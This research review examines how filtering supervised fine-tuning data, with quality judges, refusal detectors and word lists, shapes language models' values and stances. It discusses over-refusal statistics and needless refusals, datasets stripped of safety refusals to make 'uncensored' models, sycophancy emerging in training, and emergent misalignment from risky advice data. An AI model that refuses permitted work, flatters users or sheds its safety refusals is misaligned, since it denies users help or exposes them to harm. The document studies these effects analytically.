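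Each candidate had to pass two LLM judges. The hallucination gate compared the answer's claims with the passage the teacher had used, and the reward gate graded the answer's general quality without access to the passage. For the largest teacher, the reward gate rejected 54% of candidates, the hallucination gate rejected 26%, and 18% failed both, so most rejected candidates failed only one gate.

On a separate benchmark of dialogues with known labels, a judge that graded only general quality rejected most of the answers that were faithful to their sources. It passed 14% to 45% of them, depending on the judge's size. These rates also depend on the passing threshold and on the judge not being given the sources, so they don't apply to all quality filters.

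The team then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the different datasets and compared its answers to 1,400 new questions with reference answers. This table gives the scores on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1:

| Teacher | No filter | Both gates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 0.523 | 0.539 |
| 4 billion parameters | 0.558 | 0.561 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.573 | 0.576 |

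Without filtering, replacing the smallest teacher with the largest raised the score by about 0.05. Filtering added 0.016 for the smallest teacher and only 0.003 for each of the larger ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues accept that the smaller differences could be noise. They also tried repairing rejected examples instead of discarding them, which lowered the score to 0.559 for the largest teacher. All the teachers, judges and trained models came from the same family, so the results may differ when a filter comes from another developer.

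For this kind of task, a better teacher mattered more than a better filter. This doesn't show that filtering has little effect on values, because ROUGE-L measures overlap with a reference answer, and questions about contracts and biomedical abstracts rarely require a moral or political judgment. Two models could get the same score and still give different advice about the job abroad. A stronger teacher might also produce more answers that are judged to be high quality without expressing more varied opinions.

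Fulay et al., Christian et al. and Mire et al. measured how reward models and judges rate text, but they didn't use these scorers to filter SFT data and then measure the values of the resulting model. Researchers have seldom directly tested how such filtering affects a model's values.

To test the link, a developer could filter a fixed set of responses to contested requests with a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model, then train a separate copy of the same model on each filtered set. A third copy, trained on the same number of randomly selected examples, would provide a baseline. Any consistent difference between the first two copies' advice, beyond the variation between repeated training runs, would come from the choice of scorer.

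## Tests of refusal detectors: what counts as a refusal

Teacher models sometimes decline harmless requests. Developers remove these refusals because a model that imitates them learns to decline harmless requests too. But an assistant has to decline some harmful requests, so developers keep or add examples of those refusals.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which SFT data with only about 5% refusals was often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

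*STAR-1* (2025), a safety dataset for reasoning models, shows why a developer might also filter out refusals. To prevent needless refusals, its developers had GPT-4o rewrite 1,000 harmful requests as harmless ones with a similar structure, and collected answers from DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o then graded the answers on safety, quality of reasoning and willingness to engage, and the developers kept the 915 that got full marks on all three. The same polite refusal could be a good response to an original request but a bad one to its harmless version, so a detector that uses only the response can't determine whether to keep it.

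### How detectors work

Most refusal detectors are phrase lists, small trained classifiers or LLM judges. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a guide to safety testing, warns that ready-made classifiers are trained on generic data and may miss the way a particular application refuses.

*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, compared three refusal detectors with human labels on 200 responses from 32 models: a list of 31 phrases, GPT-4o, and a language model fine-tuned to judge refusals. People had labeled 94 of the responses as refusals. The phrase list found 53 of these and missed the rest mostly because they declined in indirect language. The fine-tuned judge found 87. Of the 106 other responses, the list wrongly flagged four and the fine-tuned judge 13.

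*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that on another benchmark, XSTest, the trained classifier WildGuard matched the human consensus on 96.3% of responses, compared with 90.0% for phrase matching. WildGuard's agreement fell to 89.5% when the comparison included responses on which the annotators had disagreed. Those responses asked for clarification, or stated a limitation and then helped with part of the request.

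The position of a phrase also matters. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) checked 67 responses that a phrase list had flagged and found that 63 were refusals, including all 54 that opened with the phrase. The other four were substantive answers to prompts about North Korea, with the phrase in the middle. A rule that checked only the opening words would not have flagged these four, or the earlier answer about naloxone, where "I can't tell you otherwise" comes partway through. But it would miss refusals that begin with something else.

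An LLM judge can use more context than a phrase list, but it may refuse to classify the responses. *Cannot or Should Not?* reports that OpenAI's o1 frequently declined when asked to classify refusals. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) raises the same concern, so it uses a phrase list and human review of the responses.

### Answers that resemble refusals

That list included "I don't" and "I do not", which is reasonable when a person makes the final decision. Without human review, a list like this would delete many useful answers. Here are four invented examples:

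| Response | Matching phrase | What the response does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I'm sorry, but Sydney isn't the capital of Australia. Canberra is." | "I'm sorry" | Corrects a mistake |
| "I cannot be certain without an X-ray, but it sounds like a sprain. Rest it and keep it raised." | "I cannot" | Answers with a hedge |
| "I can't write the whole essay for you, but here's an outline and a first paragraph." | "I can't" | Gives partial help |
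| "I don't know who won. The match took place after my training data ends." | "I don't" | Admits ignorance |

A filter that removed all four kinds would leave fewer examples of the assistant contradicting a user or admitting a limit. A developer who used the filtered data to make a model more helpful could unintentionally make it more sycophantic or overconfident.

Refusal detectors can also mistake sympathy for refusal. *sudoLLM* (2025) gives the example of a medical answer that opens with "I am sorry to hear about the discomfort you are feeling" and goes on to give advice. *GEITje 7B Ultra* (2024), a paper on a Dutch chatbot, removed every training example containing "sorry" or the Dutch "spijt me". Applied literally, this rule would delete an apology letter that a user had requested.

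Some models complain about a request and then fulfill it. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024) reports that phrase matching misclassified many such responses. Because the study's questions had yes-or-no answers, it could fix this by looking for an answer before looking for refusal phrases. Most instruction data doesn't allow such a simple check.

Whether partial help counts as a refusal depends on the definition. The judge prompt in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) has a separate label for responses that engage safely while withholding something harmful. It classifies a response that only suggests alternatives as a direct refusal, whereas the prompt in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* classifies this as an indirect refusal. Mixed responses can be common. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) trained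 models to decline questions that an image couldn't answer, and in some versions about a third of the responses both answered and refused.

Detectors also miss refusals that don't sound like refusals. According to *Refusal Steering* (2025), Chinese models often respond to politically sensitive questions by changing the subject, leaving out information or repeating the state's position. The paper uses an LLM judge with twelve categories of refusal because phrase lists couldn't catch these responses. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of open refusals and evasions, and a phrase list removes 90% of the open refusals but only 10% of the evasions. Evasions then make up 90% of the remaining refusals, so a model trained on the filtered data mostly learns to decline without saying so.

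### Unable or unwilling

*Cannot or Should Not?* divides refusals into 16 categories in two groups. The "should not" group includes refusals on grounds of law, privacy, explicit content and dangerous information. The "cannot" group includes refusals due to missing skills, missing context, false premises and events after the model's training data ends. A refusal can belong to several categories. For example, a model may refuse to draw a graphic image both because it cannot produce images and because the content is graphic.

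The team collected 8,650 refusals from public datasets. More than half came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of users' conversations with chatbots, and others came from OpenOrca, ShareGPT and Alpaca. GPT-4o suggested categories for each refusal, and one of eight annotators checked them. Four people then independently labeled 501 of the refusals without seeing the suggestions. All four chose the same single category in only 27% of cases, though at least three shared a label in more than 70%. The researchers picked these 501 for variety, so they probably include more ambiguous cases than ordinary data.

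Their best classifier agreed with the majority of annotators 52.47% of the time, slightly ahead of the best LLM they tested, Mistral Large, at 52.10%. Random guessing would give the classifier about 8%. These figures measure how well a system identifies the *reason* for a refusal, which is much harder than detecting one. The classifier cost about half a cent per 1,000 responses, compared with $10 for GPT-4o, so a developer could afford to run it over a whole dataset.

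Many refusals in the public datasets gave no reason, and the team found no refusals about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers also note that refusals had already been removed from some public datasets. Their collection therefore can't show how often the original teachers refused, or why.

A developer may want to remove one of the two groups and keep the other, but a detector that only outputs "refusal" would treat "I can't open that link" and "I won't discuss that religion" alike. Deleting the first kind removes examples of a model being honest about what it can do.

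### When refusals are rare

When refusals are rare, even an accurate detector can remove more non-refusals than refusals. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 responses, of which 1,000 are refusals, and a detector finds 95% of the refusals but wrongly flags 2% of the other responses. The filter removes 950 refusals and 1,980 other responses, and leaves 50 refusals in the data. About two-thirds of the deleted examples are not refusals.

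The filter removes less than 3% of the dataset, but the false positives are unlikely to be spread evenly, because medical, legal and moral advice often contains "I cannot" and code rarely does.

The 2% false-positive rate is not especially pessimistic, since the rates in the biosecurity study were 3.8% for the phrase list and 12.3% for the fine-tuned judge. The responses in that study were probably harder to classify than ordinary ones, so the rates would likely be lower on a typical instruction set.

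The share of refusals depends on the teacher and the requests. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) counted responses that matched refusal phrases on 14,000 medical exam questions, where nearly any refusal is needless. Llama-70B had 633, or 4.5%, while GPT-4o had 40, or 0.3%. Fine-tuning Llama-70B for a warmer tone reduced its count to 50, but the same training raised Mistral-small's from 60 to 91. The share can be much higher in existing datasets. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of cybercrime, sampled 500 responses from each of seven ordinary datasets and found that an average of 58 per dataset, or 11.6%, matched refusal phrases.

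With the same detector, these shares give very different results:

| Refusals per 100,000 responses | Refusals removed | Other responses removed | Refusals as a share of removals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 285 | 1,994 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 1,980 | 32% |
| 4,500 | 4,275 | 1,910 | 69% |
| 11,600 | 11,020 | 1,768 | 86% |

A filter that worked well on responses from a cautious teacher can therefore do more harm than good after the developer switches to a teacher that seldom refuses. Reading 100 of the deleted examples would usually reveal the problem.

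### The "uncensored" datasets of 2023

In 2023, many developers trained open models on ChatGPT's responses. One popular source was ShareGPT, a collection of conversations shared by users, which supplied the training data for a model called Vicuna. Some developers released versions without the examples in which ChatGPT refused. A copy that noznarb posted in *ShareGPT_Vicuna_unfiltered* includes several of the cleaning scripts.

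In *Uncensored Models*, Eric Hartford describes adapting the Vicuna script for WizardLM, a set of 70,000 requests and responses generated with GPT-3.5. The programmer Simon Willison compared the dataset before and after filtering in *Comparing two training datasets using sqlite-utils* and found that the script had removed 15,026 examples, about 21%, to produce the file with "unfiltered" in its name.

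Willison soon found examples that looked like mistakes. One request asked for the most frequent digit in a text but didn't include the text, and the response apologized and asked for it. The script deleted any response containing a phrase on its list, which included "I'm sorry," but also "respectful" and "morally". At least one version of the list also contained "domestic violence" and "regulations".

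*Better Uncensored*, a project that built replacement datasets, accuses the earlier developers of deliberately removing mentions of feminism, LGBT people and racism to make models more conservative. Filtering with a word list that includes those terms removes discussions of the subjects along with any refusals, though the list doesn't prove a motive. The project trained separate classifiers for refusals and for unrequested moralizing, and tried to repair conversations instead of deleting them.

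Some developers had a practical reason for removing refusals. In *The Poison of Alignment*, Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues (2023) removed "aligned" answers, meaning those reluctant to give the requested information, from a mix of their own app's conversations and a public dataset. This cut the data by about a third. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the rest scored 49.3% on MMLU, a set of academic questions, compared with 45.6% when trained on the full mix. It also did better on three other benchmarks, including a reported 33% improvement in coding, though this was a gain of five problems on a 164-problem test. The researchers didn't test removing a random third of the data, so the results don't show that refusals in particular had lowered the scores.

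The amount of data removed varied widely. *Instruction Tuning with Human Curriculum* (2023) used a filter for phrases such as "As an AI", which removed only 1–2% of a synthetic dataset.

### Hermes 4 and RefusalBench

Nous Research, the company behind the Hermes models, continued this approach openly. *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang, 2024) lists "removal of refusals" among the steps for cleaning the SFT data. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of about 5 million examples that combines a significant portion of the Hermes 3 data with newly generated material. LLM judges graded the generated answers on criteria such as relevance and tone, and might have rejected refusals on those grounds, but the report's main text doesn't name a refusal filter.

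The company also built a benchmark, RefusalBench, with 166 handwritten prompts in 32 categories of request that leading models usually refuse. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each response was a refusal. A higher score means fewer refusals, except in three categories where refusing earns the point: harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide or self-harm. The report gives these scores, averaged over five runs:

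| Model | RefusalBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Hermes 4 405B, reasoning | 57.1 |
| Grok 4 | 51.3 |
| Hermes 4 405B, without reasoning | 43.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.7 |
| GPT-4o | 17.67 |
| GPT-5 | 11.34 |

If the prompts were spread evenly over the categories, a model that refused everything would score about 9, so GPT-5 was close to refusing every prompt. This doesn't mean GPT-5 is over-cautious in general, because the benchmark consists of requests that tend to cause refusals. A single score also doesn't show how a model did on the three reversed categories. A supportive reply to a suicidal user might lose a point if the judge didn't count it as a refusal.

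These scores don't isolate the effect of filtering. Hermes 4 405B started from Llama 3.1, but its training differed from that of Meta's own assistant in many ways besides how it treated refusals. Reasoning raised its score by 14 points with no change in training data, and raised the score of the 14-billion-parameter version, which started from Qwen3, by 34 points, from 39.9 to 74.3. To measure the filter's effect, Nous Research would have to train the same model on the same data with the refusals left in. Other training experiments do suggest that filtering changes how often models refuse.

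### Imposed values or lost safety

Hartford argues that ChatGPT's refusals pass on American popular culture and a progressive political bias to every model that imitates them. He thinks Christians, Muslims, Democrats and Republicans should each be able to have a model that fits their values, and that developers need a model without built-in refusals to start from. He adds that refusals block legitimate uses, such as writing a novel with evil characters. A reader's comment under the post asks how he would identify a biased answer without introducing a bias of his own, which is a good objection, and the word lists suggest that this was a real problem.

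Refusals can reflect a government's political positions. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, searched automatically for topics that models decline to discuss. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 showed patterns consistent with training for censorship, including memorized answers that matched Chinese Communist Party positions. Perplexity's modified version resisted this censorship, but some of the refusals returned when the researchers compressed it.

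People who object to removing refusals worry about what the resulting models will help users do. Hartford himself accepts that public chatbots should decline to explain how to build bombs. The Hermes 3 report argues that guardrails belong in the surrounding system instead of the model. This works for a company that runs a chatbot, but someone who downloads a model can run it without guardrails.

Such models are easy to find. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 12,360 repositories on Hugging Face associated with removing safety guardrails. About two-thirds held compressed copies of other models. The count includes models modified by any method, not just data filtering, and does not measure harm.

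Both sides could accept a filter that removed political censorship and needless caution but kept refusals to help with serious violence. To build one, a developer would need to know the reason for each refusal, but the best classifier in *Cannot or Should Not?* agreed with most annotators on that reason only about half the time.

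## Training experiments in which the data mix set the model's values

An error in any filter affects a model's values only if the model picks up the mix of answers in its training data. Two research groups have tested this by training copies of the same base model on different data and comparing the models' stances.

### WildChat against Alpaca

Bhatia and colleagues trained four base models, Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion, on two popular instruction sets. One was 255,751 English conversations from WildChat between real users and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The other was 46,801 examples from Alpaca, which an older OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written examples. The team saved copies of each model during training and gave every copy the 550-question stance test described earlier.

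They report two measures for each stance on a topic. Drift magnitude is the change in the stance's average probability between two points in training:

M = v(end) − v(start)

Drift time is the fraction of training that passes before the probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of its peak or low point. If the probability of a neutral answer rises from 0.3 to a peak of 0.6 during 1,000 steps of training, and comes within that peak's confidence interval at step 200, the drift magnitude is 0.3 and the drift time is 0.2.

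On immigration, training the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised its probability of a neutral answer by 0.38. Training it on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The other topics followed the same pattern, with more neutral answers after WildChat and more supportive ones after Alpaca. The WildChat shift on immigration had a drift time of 0.09, meaning it was nearly complete about 9% of the way through the run of roughly 6,000 steps. The team saved a copy of the model only every 500 steps, so this was around the first saved copy, and the shift may have happened sooner.

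The models' stances had shifted toward those in their training data. Bhatia and colleagues searched each dataset for examples similar to the test questions and labeled their stances. In WildChat, 72.3% of these examples were neutral, while in Alpaca 67% were supportive. Of 500 neutral WildChat examples that the team examined more closely, 62% were refusals or near-refusals and 38% were balanced discussions.

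From these figures, I roughly estimate that about 45% of the relevant WildChat examples are neutral because the model declined to take part (0.723 × 0.62). Removing all of them with a perfect refusal detector would reduce the neutral share from 72% to about 50%. The data would become much more opinionated, even though the filter did not select examples by opinion. This estimate assumes that none of the supportive or opposing examples are refusals, and it describes the data, not a trained model.

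Comparing the datasets doesn't isolate the effect of stance. WildChat has more than five times as many examples as Alpaca, its requests come from real users, and its responses come from a different teacher model. Any of these could have contributed to the difference between the models.

Not every value depends on the choice of dataset. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes fine-tuning on 5,000 random examples from Alpaca and, separately, on 5,000 from another instruction set, HelpSteer. The two sets had effects of similar size on the model's average score on a test of compassion for animals. Neither contains much about compassion for animals, so there was little difference for the model to learn.

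### When preference data changes a stance

Bhatia and colleagues next trained their models on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two standard preference datasets, using about 61,000 pairs from each. They compared DPO with PPO, which trains the model against a separate reward model, and SimPO, a simpler variant of DPO. They conclude that this stage caused little or no drift.

Most of the reported figures support calling the changes "minimal". For UltraFeedback, most of the reported changes on abortion, immigration and climate change are 0.13 or less. But SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27, which is too much to call minimal, since it is more than Alpaca had raised support for immigration.

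The changes are small, probably because the preferred and rejected responses in these datasets usually take nearly the same stance. They differ in length, tone or style, so the pairs contain little information about which stance to prefer.

To test this explanation, the team had a Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. They trained one set of models with the supportive responses marked as preferred and another with the labels reversed. With DPO, marking the supportive responses as preferred raised the smaller Llama model's support for abortion by 0.84, and reversing the labels raised its opposition by 0.90. On immigration, the increases were 0.53 and 0.46. PPO hardly changed the model's stance on either topic, and SimPO usually had a smaller effect than DPO.

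The ranking of the three methods is less certain than the effect of the labels, because the team used a learning rate for DPO 20 times that of the other two. These figures are for models first trained on WildChat. For the Alpaca-trained models, the paper reports identical drift magnitudes for Llama and Qwen on every topic, so at least one set must be wrong.

Preference optimization therefore leaves a model's stances mostly unchanged only when the paired responses differ little in stance. Developers often use a reward model or an LLM judge to choose the preferred response. If that scorer consistently favors one side of a contested question, as the reward models tested by Fulay and colleagues did on several political topics, it could create the kind of difference in stance between preferred and rejected responses that shifted these models.

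### Eleven mixtures of opinion

Liu and colleagues found that models can exaggerate an imbalance of opinions. In their experiment, they changed only the answers in the training data. They took multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans and kept those on which two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had at most a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else.

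For each pair, the team set aside half of the questions and rewrote each of the others in 25 ways for training, which gave 2,500 examples for the two parties. They then built 11 versions of the training set with the same questions and number of examples. The first group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% across the versions, in steps of ten percentage points, and the second group supplied the rest.

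Researchers trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters along five paths. All five began with SFT, and four continued with DPO, GRPO or both in either order. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a question and rewards those that score above the group's average. In the multi-stage paths, every stage before the last used a balanced data mix.

The agreement score is the share of a model's answers that match the first group, out of all answers that match either group. If p is the first group's share of the training data, the amplification score is:

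- agreement − p, when p is above 0.5
- p − agreement, when p is below 0.5

A positive score means the model leans further than its data. For example, a Llama model trained by SFT on 60% Democratic answers had an agreement score of 0.72, so its amplification score was 0.12. With 50% Democratic answers the agreement score was 0.51, and with 40% it was 0.26. The 57/43 mix from the earlier filter example falls within this range, where a small change in the data produced a larger change in the agreement score.

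This table shows amplification scores in percentage points, averaged over the three models and three pairs of groups. The team rewrote the covered questions for training and set the uncovered questions aside.

| Training path | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT only | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
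| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On questions their training data did not cover, the models moved toward the majority in that data, but usually by less than the data's imbalance. Their agreement scores rose as the first group's share went from 30% to 70%, then leveled off. A model trained on 90% Democratic answers was therefore not much more Democratic on new questions than one trained on 70%.

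Some of the amplification comes from counting only each model's most probable answer. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities, amplification on covered questions shrank but didn't disappear, and it shrank most after SFT alone. Amplification also persisted when they added five times as many academic questions to the SFT data, and when they started from models that already had instruction training.

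A more serious doubt is whether the models learned opinions at all. They answered by choosing a numbered option on a scale. When the team reversed the order of the options, the effect of the data mix usually reversed too, which suggests that the models had partly learned to prefer high or low numbers. That habit could carry over to questions the training data did not cover and make the models appear to have generalized an opinion.

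The experiment with WildChat and Alpaca doesn't have this problem, since its models answered in free text. Liu and colleagues' experiment avoids the differences in size, source and teacher that complicate comparisons between those two datasets. Together they are fairly strong evidence that the mix of answers in SFT data affects a model's stances, but neither gives a reliable estimate of how much a given change in the mix would change an ordinary assistant's stances.

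### Whether later training removes a preference

If a filter has skewed the SFT data, later training might correct the model. Liu and colleagues tested this with 11 Llama models whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mix brought all of them to equal agreement with both parties.

DPO on a balanced mix left the models close to where they started. The most partisan ones needed data with a clear majority of answers from the other side. With DPO followed by GRPO, 4 of the 11 Llama models, 5 of the 11 Qwen models and 8 of the 11 Olmo models never reached equal agreement under any mix. A developer who finds a tilt in a model would therefore do better to fix the SFT data than to rely on balanced preference data.

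Even when later training corrects a model's preference, the correction may be fragile. The team fine-tuned its finished models on 40 examples of the opposing side's answers. This flipped 20% of the answers that had matched the model's preferred side in Qwen models that had kept their first preference through later training, and 55% in those whose preference had changed. For Olmo, the figures were 26% and 64%. Two models with the same agreement score can therefore respond differently to a little more training.

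### Preferences passed on through ordinary tasks

A developer could try to avoid the problem by removing every opinion question from the data. Liu and colleagues tested whether a teacher's preferences would still pass to a student model. They had pairs of Llama teachers with opposite leanings answer 5,000 questions from each of three sets: commonsense puzzles, academic subjects and school mathematics. They then trained smaller models on the answers.

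Students of opposite teachers differed slightly in the same direction as their teachers. On covered opinion questions, the average gap was 1.5 percentage points for Qwen students, 3.6 for Llama students and 5.6 for Olmo students. The teachers were 62.8 points apart, so the students picked up about 2% to 9% of the difference.

These gaps are no larger than the variation the team saw between repeated training runs of some larger models. But each gap is an average over 45 pairs of students, so the two larger gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. The habit of choosing high or low numbers can't fully explain the transfer either, because the transfer also occurred with mathematics answers written out in full.

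The effect is small, but a content filter would have trouble preventing it, because a worked arithmetic problem contains nothing that a toxicity classifier or a search for political phrases would flag. To avoid this kind of transfer, a developer would have to test the teacher model's values before using its answers.

### Gemini with and without later training

The models in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal research update from June 2026, describes a simpler comparison using commercial models. The company's interpretability team took pretraining-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and ran SFT on them with Gemini's own data mixture. It then compared these models with the production versions, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

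The tests measured unsafe answers to harmful prompts, refusals of harmless prompts, decisions in short written dilemmas, and cheating on a programming task. The team also ran 50,000 anonymized user prompts through the models and used automatic raters to look for unwanted behavior. The SFT-only and production models had very similar results. Google DeepMind concludes that pretraining and SFT together account for most of Gemini's safety properties, and that SFT is a good place to intervene. However, the team had little success removing particular traits by filtering the SFT data.

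The researchers warn against applying the result to other model families and say it may change in future versions of Gemini. In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, one reader suggests that the company's reinforcement learning for safety may be weak. In that case, the comparison would show only that one team's later training had little effect, and stronger training elsewhere might change a model a great deal. The reader also notes that the tests might miss the properties that reinforcement learning affects.

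Another commenter asks how much of the effect comes from pretraining and how much from SFT. The comparison can't separate them, because both versions of each model had the same pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), however, reports that the way pretraining text discusses AI affects how aligned the resulting model is, and that later training weakens this effect without removing it.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that SFT always determines a model's behavior. Huang and Cai tested 741 checkpoints from 30 series of open models. Each test presented a moral verdict as the model's own, then measured how much more often the model changed that verdict after the user pushed back than after a neutral remark.

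In most of the series, models already gave in to user pressure before post-training. For Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters, a user's contrary opinion raised the rate of changed verdicts by 24 percentage points at the end of the first phase of pretraining. The effect was 59 points 2,000 steps later, after the developers had introduced data that included instructions. In Apertus, a Swiss model, the effect stayed low until supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raised it from 10 to 27 points. The timing suggests that instruction data can affect a model's values well before SFT, though the Olmo developers changed other data at the same point.

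The questions on which a finished model gives in to pressure emerged later in training. For the instruction-following version of Olmo 3, knowing the model's behavior after SFT removed 53% of the error that remained when predicting these questions from its answers without pressure. Knowing its behavior after DPO removed 92%. For the reasoning version, behavior after SFT already removed 89%. Preference optimization can thus change a model's answers to individual questions even when its average barely moves. The topic averages that Bhatia and colleagues used could hide such changes.

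### From data mixes to filters

The experiments above support one step in the argument about filters, that changing the mix of answers changes a model's values. But they varied whole datasets or chosen proportions rather than a filter's threshold, and several differences could make a filter's effect smaller or larger than the effects they found.

The most obvious difference between these experiments and filtering is the size of the change to the data mix. Liu and colleagues changed the mix in steps of ten percentage points. A filter that removes 1% of a dataset can shift the mix that far only on topics where its removals are concentrated. Opinion questions also made up at least a sixth of Liu and colleagues' SFT data, which is probably a much larger share than in a typical instruction set.

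A filter can also delete the only examples on a subject, and the model then has to generalize from the remaining data. In the opinion experiment, by contrast, an answer from one group always replaced an answer from the other, so the model saw the same questions in every mix. The data mix had a weaker effect on questions the training data didn't cover, and pretraining may matter more for those.

Some values may also be harder to shift than answers to survey questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares a Qwen model fine-tuned entirely on harmful data with one fine-tuned on none. On questions designed to reveal self-interest, the first gave aligned answers 84.5% of the time and the second 96.6%. Since the most extreme possible change in the mix moved this measure by about 12 points, an ordinary filter's effect on it could be too small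 to detect.

A direct test could adapt the experiment proposed earlier for two reward models, varying the threshold of a single filter instead. For each threshold, the developer would also build a control set by randomly removing as many examples from each topic as the filter removed. The developer would train a model on each set, ask the models contested questions that they answer in free text, and ask the same questions again after preference optimization.

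Another training set, containing only examples that passed the filter but resampled to restore the original balance of stances, would help identify the cause. If the filtered model differed from its control but a model trained on the rebalanced set did not, the change in stances would be the likely cause. If both models differed from the control, the effect would come from something else the filter changed, such as tone or length.

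*Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses a similar design to study factual accuracy. Its filter removes claims from training answers when the model doesn't reliably know them. The researchers tried several thresholds and kept 100 refusals in the data at each one, so that a change in the number of refusals couldn't explain the results. Models trained with stricter thresholds made fewer correct claims in total, but a larger share of their claims were correct. A similar experiment on values would mainly need different requests and a different test.

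It would also need enough training runs. In the opinion experiment, the agreement scores of Llama models trained by SFT had a standard deviation of about 4 points between runs that differed only in their random seed. With that much variation, about six runs per threshold would usually be enough to detect a seven-point shift in the model's stances, but detecting a one-point shift would take roughly 280 runs per threshold.

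## Training experiments in which removing examples changed little

Several teams removed the examples that seemed most responsible for a trait, retrained the model, and found that the trait remained. These results are the strongest evidence against the claim that filters determine a model's values.

### Seven traits in Olmo 3

Rosser and Lee tested this on a low-compute approximation of Olmo 3's reasoning model. They started from the 7-billion-parameter model after mid-training, the late phase of base-model training, and fine-tuned it on 25,000 examples, about 1% of the SFT set. These examples had already passed the Olmo developers' filters. To save computing power, the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

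They chose seven traits that seemed stronger after SFT than before:

- bold text and other structured formatting
- "on the one hand, on the other hand" framing
- references to ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- a politically liberal lean
- answers that favor the Chinese Communist Party's positions
- telling upset users that their feelings are valid
- refusing potentially harmful requests and redirecting the user

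All the traits except the formatting habit are values as defined earlier. For each trait, the team wrote 100 test questions and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers.

They then scored every training example for how much it probably contributed to each trait, using four kinds of method:

- A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, compared each example with synthetic answers that showed the trait or its opposite.
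- An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, read each example and graded it from −5 to 5.
- An activation method checked whether SFT had changed the model's activations on an example in the same direction as on questions that bring out the trait.
- EK-FAC, a gradient method, estimated how much each example had influenced the model's answers to such questions.

For each trait, they deleted the 10% of examples with the highest scores, retrained from the same starting point and tested the new model. They repeated this with the top 25%, and also trained models after deleting equal numbers of examples at random. For every trait except refusal, deleting the top 10% worked no better than random deletion, and deleting the top 25% left most of the trait in place. Filtering with the probe seemed to remove references to ethical frameworks, but that training run had largely failed to produce an assistant, and the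 model also scored like the untuned one on every other trait.

Only about 0.2% of the examples, or roughly 50, contained the word "valid" near a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Deleting 2,500 examples did not reduce how often the model told users that their feelings were valid.

The team also edited the data by removing the asterisks that mark bold text, but the share of answers with bold text did not fall. This is the least secure of their findings. A commenter who attempted a quick replication with Claude's help reported that removing bold from the right data reduced bold text in the answers, and understood the original test to have changed only coding data. The commenter also found that the model used bold in 69% of its answers before SFT, compared with the 29% Rosser and Lee had found, which would mean that SFT accounts for much less of the habit. The commenter warned that the replication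 might contain subtle errors.

### Whether the methods could have worked

The scoring methods might simply be bad at finding the responsible examples. To check, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on this mixture produced what researchers call emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad advice gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Each method then had to pick 6,000 examples to delete:

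| Method | Share of the risky advice deleted | Misaligned answers after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No deletion | 0% | 18.72% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activation method | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |

The judge found nearly all of the bad data, and removing it eliminated the misalignment, so filtering can work even though it failed on Olmo's traits. But this task was much easier, since half of the data was bad and all of the bad data came from one recognizable source. No comparable set of examples in the Olmo data is labeled as the cause of Olmo's liberal lean.

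The judge's instructions may also have made it bad at detecting some traits. The published prompt told it to ignore each example's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference and hedging, which could be related to emotional validation but have little to do with bold text.

The simplified training also limits the results. The imitation model gave usable answers as an assistant to only about half of the test questions, compared with 98% for the published Olmo model. A full SFT run has roughly a hundred times as many examples and might teach traits that this run only brought out because the model already had them.

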